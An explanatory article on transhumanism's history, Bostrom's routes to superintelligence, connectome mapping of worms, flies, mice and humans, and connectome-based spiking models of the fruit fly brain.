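# Transhumanism, connectomics and brain emulation as routes to superintelligence

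## What are transhumanism, connectomics and brain emulation?

Transhumanism is the view that people may, and perhaps should, use technology to exceed present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Whole brain emulation, which nobody has yet achieved for a human brain, would use a computer model of a whole brain to match its outputs by reproducing its internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail.

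Transhumanism, connectomics and brain emulation all come up in the debate about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field of thought. Most people who expect such an intellect think it will be an artificial intelligence (AI). It might also come from human minds, if people learned to improve them substantially, or to copy them onto computers and run the copies faster than brains.

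### Transhumanism from Huxley to 1998

Definitions of transhumanism differ mainly in strength. Max More's 1990 definition, which he repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, covers philosophies that seek to use science and technology to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, which More also quotes, gives the more specific goals of ending ageing and greatly increasing intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. The Oxford English Dictionary has a weaker definition, reported in *OED adds "transhumanism"* (2008) by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank. It describes a belief that humans can evolve beyond their current limitations, and does not say whether they should.

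Transhumanists hope for posthumans, beings descended or derived from humans but with basic capacities far beyond those of any present human. Max More pictures them as free of disease and inevitable death, with much greater powers of thought and a choice of bodily form.

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first head of UNESCO, wrote it in a private note on 11 February 1951 and used it that April in a public lecture in Washington, according to Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*. Many accounts wrongly give the date as 1927. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, trace the error to a book Huxley published that year and revised in 1957; only the revised edition contains the word. At least two people used the word before Huxley. The French engineer Jean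 Coutrot spoke of *transhumanisme* at a meeting in May 1939 (Dunér puts his first use in 1937), and the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall wrote of it in 1940. Coutrot was a friend of Huxley's brother Aldous, the author of *Brave New World*, so Julian may have learned the word through Aldous, but nobody has found proof.

Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism* argues that humans have become the managers of evolution on Earth, without choosing the role, and that their first task is to find out what human nature can do. Huxley wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself" for the whole species, which only scattered individuals had achieved before. He proposed to do this through education, a better social environment, limits on population growth and techniques of spiritual development, and did not discuss machines.

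Dunér thinks this is closer to brain emulation than it sounds, because Huxley elsewhere took an interest in psychedelic drugs and other means of improving people, and because later transhumanists kept his picture of humanity taking charge of its own evolution. Huxley also advocated eugenics, which Dunér offers as one reason why later transhumanists say little about him. Another reason is that people who see themselves as belonging to the future have little interest in their predecessors.

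The modern movement took shape in California. More, a philosopher who had moved there from Britain, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More defines it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. His Principles of Extropy set out a creed of perpetual progress, self-transformation and rational thinking. Early versions had a libertarian flavour, which More later toned down. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Nick Bostrom (2005) writes that the institute's email list may have mattered more than its conferences because it connected scattered enthusiasts for life extension, space travel and AI.

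More maintains that he coined "transhumanism" independently in his 1990 essay, and that Huxley's use of the word came to light years later. Dunér found a 1991 glossary in *Extropy* that credited Huxley with "transhuman" and More with "transhumanism", which is hard to reconcile fully with More's account. But she does not rule out that he came up with "transhumanism" himself.

Bostrom, a philosopher, and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted an organisation that was open to every political persuasion and that academics could take seriously. Bostrom writes that critics had found some earlier gatherings cultish. The association, now called Humanity+, had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by the mid-2000s. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that transhumanists differ from ordinary politics and futurology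 by rejecting the assumption that the human condition is fundamentally constant. People, especially philosophers, still disagree about whether we should want to change it.

### Superintelligence, its routes and its forms

In the classic argument for superintelligence, made in 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Little in the argument depends on the first mind being artificial, so a greatly improved or emulated human might also start the process if that mind were good enough at designing its successors.

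Bostrom took this wider view in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he listed five routes:

- Artificial intelligence: programmers build an intelligent system without copying any particular brain.
- Whole brain emulation: researchers scan a brain and run a model of it on a computer.
- Biological enhancement: people raise the intelligence of biological brains, chiefly by selecting or editing genes.
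- Brain–computer interfaces: devices that read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both, join a person's mind to a machine.
- Networks and organisations: better tools and institutions link many minds so that the group thinks well as a whole.

He thought AI was the most likely route to reach full superintelligence first, with emulation its main rival. He thought biological enhancement could produce people well above the present human range, but that biology would limit how far it could go. He doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence, and he expected networks to help the other routes more than to reach it themselves. The existence of several routes made him more confident that someone would eventually reach superintelligence.

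Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. In his example, an emulation running ten thousand times as fast as a biological brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. Firms and scientific communities are weak versions of this. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals such as chimpanzees, which could not do algebra however much time they had.

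The routes lead more directly to some forms of superintelligence than to others. If emulating a person were possible at all, faster hardware would let the emulation think faster and copying would increase the number of emulations, but neither alone would improve the quality of their thinking. Bostrom argued, though, that a superintelligence of any one of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

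### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. It collects input along branching fibres, and when the input pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels down a longer fibre, called the axon, to synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and neuroscientists think that much of memory consists of these changes. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them.

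To make a connectome at this level of detail, researchers need a dead brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Chemical fixatives preserve the tissue, a machine cuts it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, microscopes photograph the slices, and software traces each neuron from one image to the next while people correct its mistakes. The resulting map shows which neurons connect, but standard electron microscope images show far less of the molecules at each synapse, which help determine how strongly one cell affects the next. The map also contains no record of spikes, because the tissue is dead. To turn a connectome into a working model, researchers must get this missing information elsewhere, such as from recordings of living animals.

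### Simulation and emulation

Researchers in this field mostly distinguish between simulating a brain and emulating it, though the two would mean the same thing in everyday speech. They follow Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), who borrowed the distinction from computer science in *Whole Brain Emulation*. A simulation matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce their internal causes, while an emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces those causes.

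Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let a system have an internal state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f* that depends on the input *I*, and let a second rule *g* turn the state into an output *O*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

A second system has its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the first if, from a matching starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This relabelling allows a number in a computer's memory to represent a voltage in a cell, as long as the number changes in the corresponding way.

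Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference in the starting state grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a less strict test, which is whether the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. People's thoughts survive that noise, and a model that passed the test would behave in a way that the original brain might equally well have behaved.

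Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a diary. Suppose an engineer trains a large language model (an AI system that learns statistical patterns in text) on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make up something plausible, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. A true emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory through the same causal traces that the writer would use, or would report that it had no such memory.

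The example is a thought experiment, and better data would make it less clear-cut in practice. With letters, recordings and years of email, the language model could draw on many more of the person's memories. It would still be a simulation by this definition, because the resemblance would come from patterns in what the person wrote and said. The practical difference appears in new situations, where a model that has copied only the person's outputs has the least information to use.

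An emulation can also be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a standard for a "minimal brain emulation", which sets minimum requirements for properties such as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity to learn. A model that meets the standard is a candidate, and how closely its predictions match the real brain is measured separately. They also reserve the word "whole" for models that include at least 90% of the brain's neurons. The phrase "at a chosen level of detail" could mean anything from whole neurons down to single molecules, and nobody yet knows which level is enough.

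Emulating a particular human's brain would produce an emulated person, which transhumanists usually call an "upload". Bostrom's history breaks uploading into three steps: scan the brain in sufficient detail, reconstruct its network from the scan using models of each type of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. This is a distinct route to a thinking machine because, according to a hypothesis in Sandberg and Bostrom's paper, the engineers need not understand how a brain produces intelligence. They would need a complete enough parts list and the local rules by which the parts change from moment to moment. The hypothesis assumes that a computer can compute whatever a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that, even if this is true in principle, the calculation might be too large to carry out.

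### How the subjects connect

Transhumanism supplies one motive for brain emulation, connectomics supplies much of the data, and an emulated brain is one possible result. Emulation needs connectomes or something very like them, but connectomics would continue without transhumanists' interest, and transhumanists can focus on longer lives or better genes instead of emulation.

Some people have worked on both transhumanism and brain emulation. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden when he helped write the *Transhumanist FAQ*, and a decade later he and Bostrom wrote the 2008 paper on emulation. The paper grew out of a meeting that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute held at Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. According to the Oxford Martin School's announcement, *Workshop* (2007), experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing would attend. The participants avoided ethics and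 personal identity, but the paper lists "digital immortality" and human enhancement among the reasons to pursue emulation, along with a better test bed for neuroscience and the economic effects of being able to copy brains.

Most connectomics researchers want to know how circuits of neurons produce perception, memory and movement, and what goes wrong in disease. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly towards brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting those in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. Motives vary within that small group too. Many scientists want the basic insight that a faithful model would bring, and clinicians hope to test treatments on one before trying them on patients. Others hope that AI systems built on the brain's own architecture would be easier to align, meaning it would be easier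 to make their aims and conduct match what people intend.

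## How is a brain's wiring mapped, and how far has it got?

By October 2026, researchers had mapped the whole brains of worms and fruit flies, but less than 1% of a mouse's brain and about a millionth of a human's. The principles of mapping are much the same for all of these animals, but the work is difficult because neurons are both very thin and very long. Their finest branches are less than 100 nanometres wide and can run for millimetres or more among other cells' branches, so a map must show tiny details across a huge volume. A mistake in tracing one point on a branch also misplaces every synapse beyond it.

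### From tissue to map

Almost every map that shows individual synapses comes from electron microscopy, which uses a beam of electrons instead of light and so reveals much smaller objects. Researchers first fix the dead brain, which preserves the tissue so that they can image it without much hurry. This is partly why Zanichelli and colleagues think that mapping a mammal's whole brain is feasible in principle, while recording every neuron in a living one may not be.

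Technicians next stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, because untreated brain tissue shows very little contrast under an electron beam. The metals collect in cell membranes and darken the outline of each cell. Large blocks are hard to stain evenly. In the project summary for its grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), *BRAIN CONNECTS*, a Harvard-led team that hopes to map a whole mouse brain listed staining among the problems it must solve.

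Technicians can then cut and image the tissue in two main ways. One is to cut thin slices with a diamond knife and photograph each one. The other is to scan the exposed face of a block, shave off a still thinner layer with a beam of ions, and scan the new face. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, used the second method on a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. They first cut the tissue into 66 pieces, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a statement from UKRI, one of the project's funders. Seven microscopes then ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres on a side. The images covered 0.082 cubic millimetres, about the size of a poppy seed.

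Software aligns the images into a single volume, and the later steps depend on AI. Where two pieces of the fly's tissue met, they did not quite join up, so a generative model smoothed over the gap, Michał Januszewski of Google Research told Ars Technica. International Business Times repeated his remarks in *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. A second model, called a flood-filling network, traces the neurons. It starts from a point inside a cell and adds neighbouring voxels until it reaches a membrane on every side. Other models mark the synapses and predict which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. About 82% of the synapses that the fly team's software marked were real, and it found about 81% of the real ones. The false detections and misses roughly cancel out in the total count, but a scientist interested in a particular connection should check the images.

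The main mistakes tracing software makes are breaking one neuron into fragments and fusing two neurons into one. People correct these by proofreading. For the male fly, this took an estimated 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron if a working year has 2,000 hours. Human neurons are larger and more complicated, and in the biggest sample of human cortex so far, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each one.

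Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of mapping mouse tissue with electron microscopy. They also report that the latest software has cut key error rates at least tenfold, which would bring the cost of proofreading down to about the cost of imaging. This newer claim concerns blocks of about a cubic millimetre, and nobody has yet tried the software on a whole mammalian brain.

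Even a finished map has gaps. In the male fly, 94% of the sites that send signals lie on proofread neurons, but only 42% of the sites that receive them do. Many receiving sites are on very fine branches, which the software often fails to attach to the right cell. The fly team proofread every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections, so it is confident that it found essentially every traceable neuron. It did not find every branch, because it left many of the smaller fragments alone.

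### Expansion, barcodes and X-rays

Expansion microscopy enlarges the brain tissue instead of using a more powerful microscope. Researchers fill the tissue with a gel, anchor its proteins to the gel and add water, which makes the gel swell in every direction. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, but once the tissue has grown sixteenfold in each direction, that distance corresponds to about 16 nanometres of the original brain. The best-known expansion method for mapping wiring is LICONN, short for light-microscopy-based connectomics. High-expansion methods have reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres in the plane of the image, which is enough to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex.

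The main attraction of expansion is that it preserves molecules that electron microscopy mostly misses, such as the receptors at each synapse. Researchers have labeled about 20 kinds of protein in expanded tissue, but only in small samples. Staining a whole brain this way would need improvements of several orders of magnitude. Large pieces of tissue may also swell unevenly and distort the wiring.

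Barcoding is meant to reduce proofreading. In PRISM, a method from the research organisation E11 Bio, each neuron makes its own combination of marker proteins, which researchers can read under a microscope after expanding the tissue. If two separated fragments carry the same combination, they probably belong to the same cell, even if the software cannot follow the branch between them. E11 Bio has shown that this works in a small sample but not yet at scale. The neurons must make the proteins while the animal is alive, so researchers have to genetically modify the neurons beforehand. Such modification is routine in mice but would be a serious obstacle in people.

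X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, so researchers can make fewer cuts and have fewer seams to repair. Under specialised laboratory conditions, X-ray microscopes have resolved details smaller than 40 nanometres, fine enough to see individual synapses, but at that resolution they are too slow to image a whole brain. The largest project in the field, an Asia-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE, prioritises speed. It uses about ten synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays, and has reached a rate of one cubic millimetre per minute. A human brain would take a little over two years at that rate. However, SYNAPSE works at 300 nanometres, which shows cell bodies and long-range pathways but not synapses, and it has no current plans to go finer. Using X-rays on expanded tissue might make synapses visible at high speed, but this is so far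 only a theoretical proposal.

### The maps so far

The table lists the main maps, with whole brains first. The male fly's figures come from Berg and colleagues, and the female fly's come from the FlyWire consortium's 2024 paper. The other figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the worm's 302 neurons, which is the traditional count. Software counted the synapses in every map except the worm's.

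| Map | What it covers | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | Whole nervous system | 302 | About 5,000 chemical synapses |
| Female fly, 2024 | Whole brain | 139,255 | About 50 million |
| Male fly, 2026 | Brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 312 million receiving sites |
| Mouse, 2025 | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | 523 million |
| Human, 2024 | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | About 150 million |

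The worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. A team at the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge spent 15 years mapping its wiring. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was far too weak for the job, so they printed the micrographs and traced the neurons with coloured pens. Besides the chemical synapses, they recorded about 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, through which electrical signals pass directly between cells.

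The result combined parts of five different worms. This was a reasonable shortcut because worms of this species have nearly identical sets of neurons, but later work found that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A composite map is therefore only a rough guide to an individual, and emulating a particular animal would require mapping that animal. Researchers have since made about ten more worm connectomes, each from a single worm.

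After a long gap, the first complete insect map, of a fruit fly larva with about 3,000 neurons, appeared in 2023, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A year later, FlyWire mapped the brain of an adult female fly. It started from 21 million images that Davi Bock's laboratory had taken, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

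The male fly map is the largest whole-brain connectome so far. Berg and colleagues released it as a preprint in October 2025, and *Cell* published the final version on 3 September 2026. Some details changed, such as the number of cell types, which rose from 11,691 to 11,710, but the number of neurons stayed at about 166,700.

UKRI reported 124 million synaptic connections in its news story, while International Business Times reported more than 300 million. A sending site in a fly's brain usually faces several receiving sites, and according to the preprint, the software found 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites. Only 40.1% of the connections, about 125 million, have a proofread neuron at both ends. UKRI probably reported this smaller count, and International Business Times the total number of receiving sites. Berg and colleagues recommend the percentage with both ends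 proofread as the most useful measure of completeness, because little can be learned about the circuit from a connection to an unidentified fragment.

Reports also disagree about which map came first. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* credits a different project with the first complete map of an adult fly's nervous system. That project joined a newly mapped nerve cord to an existing map of the brain. The male map includes an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs within one animal.

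With several fly maps, researchers can also check them against each other. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to cell types in earlier datasets and had to revise about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. Researchers who had earlier matched FlyWire to a partial map called the hemibrain had to revise more than 44% of the cell types. The cell-type definitions are converging, which is good evidence that the maps show real features of fly brains and not the quirks of one reconstruction.

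Only samples of mammal brains have been mapped. The mouse map comes from MICrONS, a US government programme that took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. It covers about 0.2% of the brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. The human sample, which Shapson-Coe and colleagues described in 2024, came from a patient having epilepsy surgery, and the original release included just 104 proofread cells. Both maps are much less finished than the fly maps, and many branches in each sample run off its edge to neurons that nobody has imaged.

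### From fly to mouse to human

Zanichelli and colleagues put the volume of a human brain at 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. The next table uses a value in the middle of that range. It calculates storage for the fly by the method they used for the larger brains, with two bytes for every 10-nanometre voxel.

| | Male fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.082 mm³ | About 500 mm³ | About 1.2 million mm³ |
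| Neurons | 166,691 | About 70 million | About 86 billion |
| Neurons per mm³ | About 2 million | About 140,000 | About 70,000 |
| Raw image data | About 160 terabytes | About 1 exabyte | 2–2.8 zettabytes |

A mouse brain has about 420 times as many neurons as a fly brain, but about 6,100 times the volume. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,400 times the volume. Volume grows faster because mammals' neurons are larger and more spread out. Imaging time depends on volume, so going from flies to mice is harder than one would expect from the neuron counts. The male fly team's seven microscopes would need about 6,600 years to image a mouse brain at the same rate. Mouse projects therefore use faster machines, such as microscopes that scan with many beams at once, and often accept thicker slices.

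Proofreading time depends more on the number and complexity of the neurons. At half an hour per neuron, the rate for the fly, a mouse brain would take about 18,000 person-years. At the 3.5 hours that reviewers spent on each human neuron, it would take about 120,000. No funder is likely to pay for either, so a map of a whole mouse brain will have to wait until software can do nearly all of the correction.

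The data would also be hard to handle. An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. As a rough check on the human estimate, the cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes), which scales up to about 1.7 zettabytes for a whole brain. One recent compression method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times, which would reduce the mouse dataset to about 8 petabytes, but researchers would still have to search and analyse the full dataset. Imaging at 25 nanometres would cut the human total to between 128 and 180 exabytes, but would make the thinnest branches harder to follow.

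The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen a long way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. These are best estimates for the whole process, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, and the zebrafish figure is partly a forecast because nobody has finished proofreading a zebrafish map. The total cost has not fallen, because researchers are mapping larger brains. At these rates, the worm map cost about $5 million, and a map of the fish, which has about 100,000 neurons, would cost about $10 million.

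At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. That is probably too low for the methods used on the fish. A mouse neuron takes up about nine times as much tissue as a larval zebrafish neuron, so it costs more to image, and its branches are longer and harder to proofread. Costs would have to fall enough to offset these differences just to reach $7 billion, and fall further to go below it.

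### Mouse and zebrafish projects in late 2026

There is no good evidence that anyone has scanned a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution. Researchers have used expansion microscopy to image entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at a lower resolution. The Allen Institute in Seattle plans to slice and image a whole hemisphere, but only at 120 nanometres. According to its grant summary, as reproduced by AI Analytics, it will image at most 10 cubic millimetres at synaptic resolution. That would be ten times the MICrONS volume but only about 2% of the brain.

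The Allen Institute and Harvard projects are both part of BRAIN CONNECTS, an NIH programme that began in 2023. It aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. NINDS, one of the NIH's institutes, lists the eleven grants that started the programme. Some fund electron microscopy of mouse brains, and others DNA-based barcodes that researchers read by sequencing.

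In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of the programme's grants as part of a wider dispute with Harvard, as reported in The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. The grants had provided more than $4 million in the previous year for work on 10 cubic millimetres in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Ila Fiete of MIT called this work a technical proof of principle for mapping the whole mouse brain. Harvard offered to replace up to 80% of lost grant money until June 2026, and the scientists looked into moving the work to another institution. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the Harvard cancellations were unlawful, but it is unclear whether these two projects recovered all their funding.

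Some of the field's leaders are moving away from mapping ever larger brains. Bock, whose images made FlyWire possible, now leads a $19 million effort to run many smaller electron microscopy projects for biologists who lack the equipment. Forrest Collman, a neuroscientist who worked on MICrONS, told The New York Times (2025) that some of the barriers to mapping a whole mouse brain were starting to fall, but he did not expect anyone to map a human brain soon.

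The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate to have its brain's wiring completely mapped. At five days old its brain occupies about 0.08 cubic millimetres, nearly the same as the male fly's nervous system, so current equipment can image it. Svara and colleagues imaged almost a whole larval brain at synaptic resolution in 2022. Software has since traced the neurons and marked the synapses, but in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the proofreading to take a few more years. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia are also working on larval fish. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* described work on fish and mice as ongoing.

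One of the fish could be especially valuable because, once its connectome is ready, researchers will have both the wiring and the activity of nearly a whole vertebrate brain. Before imaging the brain with electron microscopes, a team that included Google researchers recorded the activity of more than 70,000 of its neurons for about two hours while the fish responded to moving patterns, flashes of light and other visual stimuli. Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome about a year after their report.

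## Can a wiring diagram be turned into a working brain model?

Researchers can turn a connectome into a running model, and models of a few fruit fly circuits predict quite well which neurons will respond to a stimulus. Nobody has yet built a model that shows an animal's full range of behaviour or learns as the animal does. Modellers have to measure, guess or fit much of the information that a connectome lacks.

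### From a table of connections to a spike

Modellers first write the connectome as a matrix, a table with one row and one column for every neuron. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a version in which the entry *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. Most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons do not connect. In a signed matrix, a positive entry means the sender excites the receiver, pushing it towards firing, and a negative entry means the sender inhibits it. Modellers usually infer the sign from the neurotransmitter that software predicts for the sender.

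They also need a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most connectome-based models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. This is a point neuron, a simplified model neuron without spatial structure, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. It is "leaky" because its voltage drifts back to a resting level when no input arrives. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the fruit fly's brain:

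d*v<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = (*g<sub>i</sub>* − (*v<sub>i</sub>* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*, and d*g<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = −*g<sub>i</sub>* / *τ*.

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the neuron's voltage and *V*<sub>rest</sub> is its resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV). The input from its synapses, *g<sub>i</sub>*, is also in millivolts. The voltage responds over a time *T* of 20 milliseconds (ms), and the input fades over a time *τ* of 5 ms. When neuron *j* fires, *g<sub>i</sub>* jumps 1.8 ms later by

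*w<sub>ij</sub>* = *W* × *A<sub>ij</sub>*,

where *W* is a global scale of 0.275 mV per synapse. If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires. Its voltage then returns to −52 mV, its input returns to zero, and it cannot respond for 2.2 ms.

Suppose that neuron C receives 100 excitatory synapses from neuron A and 40 inhibitory synapses from neuron B. One spike from A adds 27.5 mV to C's input. C's voltage rises by much less than that, because it responds slowly and the input is already fading. It peaks at −47.7 mV after about 9 ms and sinks back without a spike. A second spike from A, 10 ms after the first, makes C fire:

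| Time | Event | Input *g* | Voltage *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | A's first spike takes effect | 0 → 27.5 mV | −52.0 mV |
| 5 ms | Input fades, voltage rises | 10.1 mV | −48.2 mV |
| 10 ms | A's second spike takes effect | 3.7 → 31.2 mV | −47.7 mV |
| 13.1 ms | C reaches its threshold and fires | 16.9 → 0 mV | −45.0 → −52.0 mV |

If B's spike takes effect at the same time as A's second spike, it subtracts 11 mV from the input. C's voltage then peaks at −45.8 mV, just below the threshold.

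### A simulated fly tastes sugar

Shiu and colleagues ran these equations for 127,400 neurons from an early release of FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same voltages and time constants, taken from earlier studies, and adjusted only *W*. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an older spiking model of 20,089 neurons, with connections that software predicted from images of neurons.

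When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 10 to 200 spikes per second, and MN9 fired in response. This result alone shows little, because they had chosen *W* so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

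Other results are better evidence, because the team did not tune *W* to produce them. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connectome, but in only 1 of 100 when the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Sugar on one side of the simulated fly activated MN9 more strongly on the opposite side, which is consistent with real flies curving the proboscis towards food. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and trigger feeding. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight made MN9 fire when the team activated them directly.

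The team then tested new predictions on live flies using optogenetics, a technique that genetically modifies neurons so that light can switch them on or off. They activated 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region, one at a time. The model predicted that 11 of these would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also made the fly lift its proboscis, although the model predicted that they would not.

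Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both parts. In a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, three neurons that are probably inhibitory cancel the second group's input, an effect that can't be inferred from the two synapse counts alone.

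Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could check agreed with experiments. These were mostly yes-or-no predictions about feeding and grooming, such as whether activating a cell type moves the proboscis. The figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces or how closely the simulated firing rates match real ones. Shiu and colleagues think the simulated rates are unlikely to be accurate.

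Most of the 106 cell types in the screen do not move the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87% of them. The model was right for 95%. Without the screen, its overall accuracy falls to 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, *W*. The result did not depend on a precise value of *W*, since accuracy stayed at 85% or higher when the team raised or lowered it by 30%.

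The model's assumption about glutamate mattered more. This neurotransmitter can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, but the model treats it as always inhibitory. When the team assumed it was always excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

### What the wiring leaves out

Two of the model's mistakes show what kind of information it lacks. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. This may be why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, which probably depends on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act beyond the synapse. When the team disabled a gene for processing neuropeptides in Usnea cells, flies behaved as they did when the cells were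 silent.

A typical connectome lacks several things that could affect how a brain works:

- Synaptic strength: the number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other.
- Cell properties: neurons have different ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through their membranes, and so they respond differently to the same input.
- Neuromodulators: chemicals such as dopamine and many neuropeptides change how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of such signals.
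- Gap junctions: researchers cannot identify these direct electrical connections in the FlyWire images.
- Glia: these non-neuronal cells also influence neural activity, but nobody knows how much of what they do a model must include.
- Update rules: these are the rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience.

The worm *C. elegans* gives an idea of how much the omissions matter. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time with light in 113 worms while recording the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and compared the responses with a model built from the wiring diagram. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to have larger ones, but the overall agreement was poor. The *R*², which would be 1 for a perfect match,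 was below zero, meaning that the model did worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

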